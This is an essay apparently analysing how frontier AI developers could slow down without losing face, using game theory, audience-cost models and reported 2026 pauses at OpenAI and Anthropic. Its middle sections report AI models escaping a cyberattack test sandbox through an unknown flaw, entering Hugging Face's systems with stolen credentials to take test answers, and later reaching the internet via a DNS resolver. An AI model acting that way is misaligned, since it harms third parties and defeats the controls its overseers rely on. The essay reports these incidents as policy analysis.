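# Face-saving off-ramps for frontier AI developers that want to slow down

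## What is an off-ramp, and why would an AI developer need one?

An off-ramp is an arrangement that lets a party leave a contest with less harm to itself than if it simply gave way. The term comes from the exit lanes of American highways, and diplomats and journalists use it mostly for wars and standoffs. A government that has threatened or invaded a neighbor may privately want to stop but fear that its public will punish a leader who backs down. An opponent or mediator who wants the fighting to end can then offer something that makes stopping easier, such as a minor concession that the leader can present at home as a gain.

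In 2026 a similar problem appeared in a commercial race. The heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that AI development should slow down. More than a thousand people who work for those companies, including one of the chief executives, had already signed a statement that competition pressures each company not to slow down alone. A company in that situation would like to slow down but expects to be worse off if it does.

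### What developers do, and what they could slow

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable yet built. The best known are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI (Grok). Each begins a new model with pre-training, a long and expensive computation in which the model learns from a very large amount of data. Further training then shapes its skills and behavior. Staff test the model, use it inside the company, and usually release it to customers.

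Internal use matters more than it once did because developers now use their models to help build more capable successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, which in the extreme would happen without human involvement. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

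A developer can slow down at several points. It can put off training, as OpenAI did in the summer (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*) and Anthropic did in the autumn. It can also finish a model and wait before using it for research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has announced an experimental 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He has also suggested that Congress consider a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Finally, a developer can hold back a release.

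Delaying a model's public release has different effects from delaying its internal use. Everyone notices a late release, and customers may go elsewhere, but the company may advance as fast as before if it keeps using the unreleased model to build its successor. Delaying internal use acts directly on the feedback loop that worries people most, in which AI models help build better ones, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is keeping to the delay.

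A slowdown, which the companies call pacing, is a deliberate cut in the rate at which a developer makes its models more capable. A pause is the extreme case, a temporary halt to training or to all work on more capable models. The chief executives say they are not proposing a pause. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, attributed the preference for slowing over pausing to a kind of fatalism. People in the industry assume that somebody will sooner or later invent whatever can be invented,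 so an indefinite pause looks impractical to them, while a slowdown might leave time to get the safeguards right.

The weakness of Altman's phrase is that outsiders can't check whether a company has slowed, because they don't know how fast it would otherwise have gone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman on 30 November 2026, proposed a different sort of limit, a ceiling on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. A developer could respect a speed limit for years and still end up above any such ceiling.

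### Face and position

A developer that slows down can lose face, meaning its standing with investors, staff, customers, rivals and governments. It can also lose its competitive position, meaning its technical lead, market share, revenue, talent and influence.

Suppose a chief executive has told investors all year that her company's next model will lead the field, and then announces a three-month delay for safety work. Analysts suspect that the model has disappointed. If the company's technology is as good as it was before the announcement, the company has so far lost only face. If a competitor then uses those three months to release a better model and wins a bank's business with it, the company has also lost position. That second loss would be just as large if no analyst had commented on the delay.

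One loss can lead to the other, since investors who doubt a company may stop paying for its computers, but the two need different remedies. A respectable public reason for the delay may spare the chief executive embarrassment, though the bank would still stay with the competitor. A payment might make up for the bank's business but still leave investors thinking the company had fallen behind.

### How the question became practical

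People were calling for AI to slow down before the companies took an interest in the idea. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. The pause would have applied only to training models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and not to other AI research or products already on the market (Future of Life Institute, *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, 2023). More than 30,000 people signed. A year later, the institute's Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies "have not paused" and, in his view, had if anything sped up. Max Tegmark, who organized the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them, and that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting.

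Competition may not be the whole explanation. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, developers had no good use for the extra time and would not have taken an off-ramp even if one had existed. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish Tegmark's explanation from Amodei's, since either would have led to the same refusal.

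The mood changed when OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in software that served it and used the flaw to reach the internet. They then took the test's answers from Hugging Face's production database, partly with stolen credentials. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

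The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but it alarmed people because nobody had told the models to carry it out. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Amodei argued that a more capable group of AI agents, equally out of line with its makers' intentions, could do catastrophic harm. He estimated that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. He also urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had been its own. Whatever he intended, this advice has some diplomatic value, because a company that follows it can slow down in response to a danger the whole industry shares, without admitting to a failure of its own or exploiting OpenAI's.

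A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance capabilities faster than anyone could understand or control, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow that acceleration alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later with a third party's support, rather than a pause.

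An early version of the statement carried 1,171 names, and the count passed 1,200 by 29 July. *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), a congressman's press statement, put it above 1,300 by 4 August. Company leaders also supported the statement. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported.

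Amodei went further on 12 September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
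3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China's above all, and to verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately and unilaterally. The other steps depend on other people, and Amodei does not insist on taking them in order.

His rivals answered within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier appeals, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30 that afternoon. At seven in the evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction and said the details needed work. These men seldom agree in public, but agreement of this kind commits them to little. In the replies that Berkowitz quoted, none of the three named a rate,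 a date or a test result that would make his company slow down. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but in early December VandeHei and Allen still found no new laws or real enforcement.

### Why the way out needs a builder

The comparison with war fails at an important point, because a frontier developer's competitors have no commercial reason to help it retreat. A state that wants its enemy to retreat has a motive to make retreat easy, and it can help by holding its fire, granting a small demand, or keeping quiet about who gave way. If Anthropic slows and OpenAI does not, OpenAI gains customers and perhaps the technical lead. Each company would suffer in a catastrophe, so each may prefer that all of them slow together. But they would still need an arrangement, and competitors who meet to agree on how fast they will all move may run into antitrust law.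 Somebody else therefore has to create the off-ramp, or at least permit the developers to create it.

The audience also differs, because a leader who retreats from a war answers chiefly to a domestic public, while a developer answers to investors, staff and governments, who want different things. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in the days after the chief executives spoke, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. VandeHei and Allen reported that some staff, by contrast, want to stop training new models entirely. Careful conduct can also help a company hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that competitors became interested in the practice after a few candidates told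 them this.

Developers face political pressure both to keep going and to slow down. The Trump administration has not wanted to lose ground to China, while members of Congress were already calling for a crackdown before the September essay. On the night of the essay, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they did not, their appeals would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture (rules that suit the established companies) or an election stunt. So a developer that slows down may lose face with its investors, and one that has called for a slowdown but carries on as before may lose face in Washington.

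Four kinds of device might serve as an off-ramp under these conditions:

- A conditional commitment is a promise to act that takes effect only if named others do the same or a stated event occurs; in the scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, the event is a model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities.
- A developer can hand the decision to a third party, such as a regulator or a panel of evaluators, so that the order to slow down comes from outside the company.
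- A legal safe harbor, a rule that protects stated conduct from liability if a company meets set conditions, could let competitors agree on a pace without fear of an antitrust suit.
- Compensation gives a developer money or another benefit in return for what it gives up, and a buyout goes further by purchasing a company, an asset or a right so that the owner stops using it.

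## What does a developer lose by slowing down alone?

Which of these devices would help a developer depends on what it stands to lose. The most obvious loss is its technical lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes a six-week delay "very substantial". Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

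A company that falls behind may also lose influence. Amodei calls it a "race to the top" when competitors copy Anthropic's careful practices, and he says this works better if Anthropic is in front. On that view, a company that slows down alone gives up some of its power to slow the others.

A company that slows down alone may lose funding as well as customers, and researchers who prefer to work where the best models are may leave. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest public share offering on record. A company that needs that much money has to worry about rumors that it has fallen behind.

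A developer that slows down alone can look beaten, or unsafe if people suspect an accident. Such rumors damage its reputation even if they are false. It is less likely to be accused of hypocrisy than a company that asks for restraint and keeps racing.

### A game for two developers

An example from game theory shows why it matters which loss a developer faces. Suppose two equally strong developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will choose. If both slow, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets only 1, because they share a higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that slows while the other races gets 0. The payoff from racing while the other slows is harder to guess, so the table gives two values for it. The numbers are invented, but their relative sizes matter.

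| Version of the game | If the rival slows | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone pays 2, no face cost | Slow 3, race 2 | Slow 0, race 1 |
| Racing alone pays 2, slowing costs 1.5 in face | Slow 1.5, race 2 | Slow −1.5, race 1 |
| Racing alone pays 4, no face cost | Slow 3, race 4 | Slow 0, race 1 |

When racing alone is worth 2 and nobody loses face, mutual slowdown is stable, because a developer that expects its rival to slow gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing. Mutual racing is also stable, because a developer that slows while its rival races gets 0 instead of 1. Each developer's better choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to slow. If that probability is *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

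If loss of face takes 1.5 off the payoff of any developer that slows, racing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A developer whose rival slows gets 1.5 by slowing and 2 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −1.5 by slowing and 1 by racing. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 1.5 each if both slowed. Any loss of face above 1 has this effect. With a smaller loss, mutual slowdown is still possible, but each developer needs more confidence in the other. At a loss of 0.5, a developer should slow only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. A face-saving device can rescue the slowdown here because it restores the original game, in which each developer needs only some confidence in the other.

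If racing alone is worth 4, perhaps because the winner gains a lead that nobody can close, saving face is not enough to make mutual slowdown stable. A developer that expects its rival to slow gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, even if it loses no face. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios called the companies' situation in July. Somebody has to close the gap between 4 and 3, for instance by paying the developer that slows or penalizing the one that races. Saving face would at least make the gap easier to close, since a loss of 1.5 in face would widen it to 2.5.

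Face-saving devices are enough only if a developer would rather slow down with its rivals than race ahead of them. It's hard to tell from public statements whether the companies would, because an executive who hopes to pull ahead once the others have slowed has good reason to say the same thing as one who would slow down with them.

The example also simplifies face in two ways. First, it assumes that a developer loses the same 1.5 whether it slows down alone or with others, although investors have less reason to suspect a weak model when every company announces a delay at once. Second, it assumes that no developer loses face by racing, although a chief executive who has called for a slowdown may. If she would lose 1.5 either way, the two losses cancel and her incentives are the same as in the game without loss of face.

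### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for short periods in 2026, and they did so in very different circumstances. OpenAI had just had an accident. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said that right after the Hugging Face attack it had stopped running its frontier models on research tasks that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It restored these tasks one by one as it judged each of them safe. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes.)

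A second worry arose on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable enough at cyberattacks to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. When OpenAI published the August statement, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly described the pause as narrower than the word implies.

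OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It quantified few of these burdens, but estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. That is a lot for a company short of computers, and unlike the two-week pause, it is ongoing. Yet the delay did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. It announced Astra the next month, when Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* called it OpenAI's newest model. Astra might have come out earlier without the pause, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

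The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task, supposedly without internet access, sent queries to a public chatbot. It had found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and sent the queries through that. OpenAI disclosed the episode five days later and said that it had again paused training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

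This pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). But OpenAI seems to have announced the restart only on 23 October, the date given in Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so anyone relying on the company's announcements would have thought training had stopped for four weeks. The delay suggests OpenAI thought that looking paused did its reputation no harm.

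It may have been right about that. The incidents themselves made OpenAI look unsafe. By late September the company had acknowledged dozens more of them, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and Kahn took the new escape as a sign that the August fixes had been insufficient. A company in that position would probably lose more face by continuing to train as though nothing had happened. Altman could even present the first pause as a matter of principle, saying that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum", as eWeek reported. After a public accident, then, a developer may lose no face at all by slowing down, but the accident does not reduce what it loses in competitive position.

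### Anthropic slows without an accident

Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, had no such public cause. The company postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said it needed the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend). The delay will continue if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

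He announced several other measures with it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them and notes that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and has restricted the computers that run its most sensitive models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.

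The measure aimed most directly at recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve its successors. Staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but only for models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. A qualified agency could extend that wait substantially.

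Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to investor pressure to keep releasing competitive models. Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor. One would also expect such a gap from a company that fears for its position, since it would take on alone only the delay it thinks it can withstand and ask the government to impose the rest on everyone.

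Having no accident to point to was also awkward for Anthropic, because people looked for another reason for the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumors over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them overblown. Amodei insisted that the company was acting proactively and that the delay was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by any credible concern about one. That denial protects Anthropic from looking unsafe, but it also removes the simplest explanation for stopping. OpenAI had the opposite problem because its reason for stopping was obvious to everyone.

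### How much time the steps buy

Amodei's claim that six weeks is a lot concerns the race between companies. A delay can matter a great deal in that race and still do little to postpone dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how long each measure would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The estimates are medians from a model of AI development by Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress.

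| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. For the 14-day wait, he assumed that the developer would keep to it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, not just once. The figures are middle values from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

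The six-week delay to pre-training does far less. Lifland's model estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the postponed run can then use what they learn. A 14-day wait is shorter, but it interrupts the feedback loop at every new model.

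If Lifland is roughly right, Anthropic may also be giving up less of its position than "six weeks" suggests. Its next model will arrive later than planned, and customers may notice, but the underlying progress that determines who builds the most capable systems would slip by much less than six weeks. The two estimates are compatible because a delay can greatly reduce sales while barely slowing research. This is a poor bargain for someone who wants to slow AI down, because the company loses revenue and AI progress is delayed by only a few days.

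Even the longer wait falls well short of the many years of slowdown that Lifland believes would be needed to make the risk very small. He still welcomes the 14-day experiment, partly because it lets a company practice the technique.

### What investors made of it

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7% at the market open, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) put the day's rise at 11.4%, to $102.32. Investors appear to have rewarded a developer for slowing down. If so, the fear of looking beaten is exaggerated.

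The share price proves very little, however, because the stock had been trading for less than two weeks and was volatile. Parekh notes that it had fallen below the offer price of $83 the week before. Figures from EconoTimes imply that it had recovered to about $92 before the essay appeared, so a rise of about 10% within days was not unusual for this stock.

Other news could also explain the rise. Even a doubtful rumor of a codebreaking breakthrough would suggest to investors that Anthropic's technology was very strong. Amodei published the delay alongside proposals for federal regulation, which some investors may have liked, for example because they hoped new rules would hold back smaller competitors. Later the same day, as Lotz reported, Altman and Brockman published their own call for limits, which made it a little less likely that Anthropic would be slowing down alone. Investors who thought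 the delay would cost Anthropic almost nothing, as Lifland's estimate might suggest, had no reason to sell.

AI stocks had fallen in September after the chief executives called for a slowdown, but that fall is no better as evidence. A share price combines what investors think of a company's standing with what they expect it to earn, so it can't separate face from position even when there is no other news. Learning how investors treat slowdowns would require many announcements by companies with no other news. The November rise does show that a developer can announce a delay without an immediate fall in its share price. Executives who say their shareholders would never accept a delay should at least have to explain this case.

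### Token gesture or real sacrifice?

Critics of Anthropic thought it had given up too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He calculated that if six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, a 14-day wait for each adds up to 84 days.

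That sum is an upper limit because it counts each wait as time with no progress, an assumption Häggström calls optimistic. Lifland's estimates of about two and four weeks are lower still. Both men think the waiting period delays progress by weeks, so they mainly disagree about whether a company deserves credit for a delay that short.

A harsher reading of the share sale is that talk of safety gave Anthropic a respectable image while it raised money. *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised that business and political pressure would not set the pace of development. The delay came 11 days later, after Anthropic had raised the $81 billion. Anthropic had little reason to announce a costly delay at that point if it cared only about the sale, though it might well have waited until then if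 it feared for its share price. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the harsher reading is right.

Anthropic was also under pressure from people who care about safety. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. A former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. Anthropic was losing face with these critics by racing, and a delay could win some of it back. If that was why Anthropic delayed, the delay could still be worthwhile, and it would suggest that outside criticism can change what a developer is comfortable doing.

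The movement of staff is the best argument that the measures are more than a token gesture. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was not only delaying a training run but also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which was a sacrifice in itself. This seems right, because a company can end a delay at any time but can't quickly recover the months its senior people spent on other work. Nolan reports that the staff who moved first will stay on safety and security work indefinitely.

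Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, is less impressed by Anthropic's history of sacrifice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it. At other times, he says, it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice in ways that outsiders can't easily see. That last possibility makes the November delay hard to judge. If Anthropic's security was too weak to protect the new model, it might have had to wait anyway, in which case it gave up nothing. The outside evaluators who, Amodei says, have begun working with the company could in principle find out whether it had to wait.

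Mowshowitz also disputes the argument that a careful company must stay in front. He says that to lead the race to the top, Anthropic must also race toward superintelligence, which makes others race harder. He points out that by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works for a company that isn't in the lead, though less powerfully. If so, a developer that slows down loses less influence than it first appears, and fear of that loss is a weaker reason to keep up.

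Häggström goes further and argues that a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, even if its competitors don't, and accept the loss of its position. This puts him on the supporting side of a debate over "SURA", short for Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness. Supporters count on the alarm that such a stop would cause as well as the delay. Amodei thinks a stop would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. An off-ramp is useful mainly to developers who disagree with Häggström, which so far includes all the leading ones.

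## Why might a way out make an opponent readier to retreat?

Military commanders have long been advised to leave a surrounded army a way out. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, traced this advice to the Chinese general Sun Tzu, around 500 BC. Trapped soldiers fight desperately because they have nothing to gain by giving up, but soldiers who can see a way out may run. When the Greek commander Xenophon had to storm a hill, he left the defenders an escape route. When he expected an attack, he lined up his own men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that they could not retreat.

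The phrase "golden bridge" seems to be Roman. Vegetius, writing in the fourth century AD, credited the general Scipio with the maxim that one should build such a bridge for a fleeing enemy. William Ury, who writes about negotiation, popularized the phrase, although he credits Sun Tzu with the idea, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Revisiting Ury's Golden Bridge*. In passages from *Getting Past No* that readers have posted on Goodreads, Ury says people commonly resist a reasonable offer because it wasn't their idea, it leaves some interest of theirs unmet, they fear losing face, or it asks too much too fast. His bridge therefore offers the other side a part in drafting the agreement and help with saving face, as well as better terms.

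Ury's point about authorship applies to AI companies. Altman supported the employees' July statement, whose wording OpenAI had helped shape. Hassabis endorsed only the direction of Amodei's September plan, which Anthropic had written alone. Google might find it easier to sign a text that its people had helped write.

Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded army a way out is harder to apply to AI developers, because nobody has surrounded them. Soldiers run through a gap because they expect to die if they stay, but a developer that stays in the race may make a lot of money. A way out will attract a developer only if law, public anger or fear of an accident has made staying in the race unpleasant.

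The exit must also lead somewhere safe. In a note to his 1910 translation of Sun Tzŭ's *The Art of War*, Lionel Giles cites the commentator Tu Mu, who thought that leaving a surrounded enemy a way out should stop him from fighting with the courage of despair, and that the general could crush him afterwards. A developer that slows down will likewise worry that its rivals will take advantage, so it will want to know what they will do once it has slowed.

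### Face depends on what a person has claimed

In *On Face-Work*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1955) gave researchers a usable concept of face, which he defined as the positive social value that a person claims through the "line" others assume he has taken in a particular encounter. A line is roughly the view of himself and the situation that his behavior expresses. On this definition, a chief executive who never said her company would lead the field loses no face when it comes second.

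Goffman also located face in the flow of events rather than in the person, so people can often save it by changing how others interpret an event they can't change. He called such efforts face-work. The University of Edinburgh's *E. Goffman, Interaction Ritual (1967)* explains that other people usually help, because one person's loss of face tends to make everyone present uncomfortable. Amodei was doing face-work on OpenAI's behalf when he urged every developer to treat the Hugging Face attack as its own.

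This cooperation depends on an audience that wants the encounter to go smoothly. The heads of AI companies may want that, since they will have to deal with each other for years. An investor who has bet against a company's shares makes money if the company looks weak, and so has no reason to spare it embarrassment. A polite explanation for a delay may therefore satisfy other executives but not the stock market.

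### Why standing firm makes retreat expensive

Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, was interested in the opposite problem of how to make a threat believable. A government that threatens a war it would hate to fight may well change its mind. It can solve this by making retreat impossible or very damaging. Schelling's example was the small American garrison in West Berlin, which could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if its soldiers had died there, no American president could have stayed out of the war.

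An escape route spoils a commitment's effect because, as Schelling wrote, the opponent will expect the government to use any loopholes it leaves. The West had a firm commitment to West Berlin but only a vague one to the unity of the whole city. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments chose the lenient reading of their obligations and did not knock it down. Schelling suspected that the Soviets had counted on this.

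Schelling's idea of face also differs from Goffman's. The loss of face that mattered most to Schelling was the loss of Soviet belief that the United States would keep its word in other places and at later times. A developer has this kind of face too. If it breaks a public promise to slow down, rivals and regulators have less reason to believe its next promise, even if its investors welcome the decision.

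Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled the penalty for retreat mathematically. In the model, two leaders dispute a prize, and at every moment each can escalate, back down or attack. A leader who backs down suffers an audience cost, which is a penalty from the leader's own public for making a threat and not carrying it out. This penalty grows as the public confrontation continues.

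In the simple version that Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, sets out, the penalty after time *t* is *c* × *t*, where *c* measures how sensitive a leader is to the audience. If war would cost *w*, the leader stops being willing to back down once *c* × *t* exceeds *w*, which happens after *t* = *w*/*c*. Suppose that war would cost either side 10, and that each public escalation adds 4 to leader A's penalty for backing down but only 2 to leader B's. (The numbers are invented, and the original model runs in continuous time.)

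| Public escalations so far | Cost to A of backing down | Cost to B of backing down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |

After the third escalation, A would lose 10 by fighting and 12 by backing down, so it would rather fight. B would still rather back down, which would lose it 6. If B foresees this, it should give up the prize at the start, when there is no penalty for doing so. This is why Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. In his model, relative military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

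Özyurt shows that a sensitive audience can also be a disadvantage. He assumes that some leaders would never back down and that others can bluff by imitating them. A, whose audience is more sensitive, has more to lose from each further round, so A will keep bluffing only if B is fairly likely to quit in that round. In equilibrium B quits at a higher rate than A, so if B holds out, people conclude sooner that B is stubborn than they would about A. This can outweigh A's advantage if the prize is small compared with the losses from war, or if people thought from the start that stubborn leaders were common.

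For a developer, the closest equivalent of escalation is another public promise to lead. Suppose its managers think that continuing at full speed will do the company 10 units of harm, through accidents, lawsuits or worse. If each promise to investors adds 4 units to the harm from announcing a delay, three promises add 12, and the managers will keep going even though they believe it is dangerous.

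That explanation requires investors to punish the broken promise itself. If they care only about lost revenue, a delay costs the developer the same regardless of its earlier promises. Anthropic's share price rose on the day it announced its delay, so any such penalty isn't automatic. The mechanism may be uncommon even among governments, since Özyurt cites two historical works that found leaders use it infrequently.

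### The price of an easy exit

An easy exit makes retreat more likely, but it also makes a promise to stand firm less believable. Suppose B makes a small concession that A can present at home as a success, which halves A's penalty for backing down. Using the numbers in the table, the penalty after the third escalation would be 6 instead of 12, so A would retreat and both sides would avoid a war. But if B had known from the beginning that it could always reduce the penalty this way, A's third escalation would not have committed A to standing firm, and B would have had no reason to give up the prize early.

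*Untying Hands* (Quek, 2021) studies what an opponent can do once leaders have made it hard for themselves to back down. It identifies three strategies: a counterthreat, reassurance, and normative framing, which appeals to shared standards of conduct. Quek presents experimental evidence that each can give leaders a reason to back down that the public will accept. But leaders who expect such help may make bolder threats in the first place.

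How much this tension matters to AI developers depends on what they have promised. A promise to investors to stay in front may do little to restrain competitors, because in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a rival's best choice is to race regardless of what the developer has promised. The promise makes it harder for the developer to slow down and gets no concession from rivals in return, so giving the developer an easy way out of it loses little.

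Competitors will rely on a developer's promise to slow down. If Anthropic can drop such a promise without consequences, OpenAI has little reason to slow down in response, and a vague clause about "changed circumstances" could do as much damage as the West's vague commitment to Berlin. An off-ramp should therefore make it easy for developers to slow down but hard to speed up again.

Conditional commitments are an exception, and they make off-ramps hard to design, because they usually include a threat to speed up again if other developers cheat. If slowing down has become comfortable and has earned the company praise, its rivals may doubt that it would carry out the threat, and may race while it waits.

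### Giving way in private

A government can also make retreat easier by keeping the dispute secret. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, finds that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, even though the target believes it less, because secrecy protects leaders from punishment at home when they give way. In Fearon's model, secrecy looks like a mistake because a private threat puts nobody's reputation at stake and is therefore easy to abandon. Kurizaki's model differs by assuming that the threatened side has a domestic audience too. He illustrates the argument with the Alaska boundary dispute.

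Suppose the target would lose 2 by giving way, another 6 from embarrassment if the public found out, and 10 in a war. Giving way to a public threat means losing 8 in total, so the target will do it only if it thinks the chance of war is above 80%. If the threat is private, the target loses only 2 by giving way and will do so if it thinks the chance is above 20%, so even a threat it thinks has a 50% chance of leading to war would make it yield.

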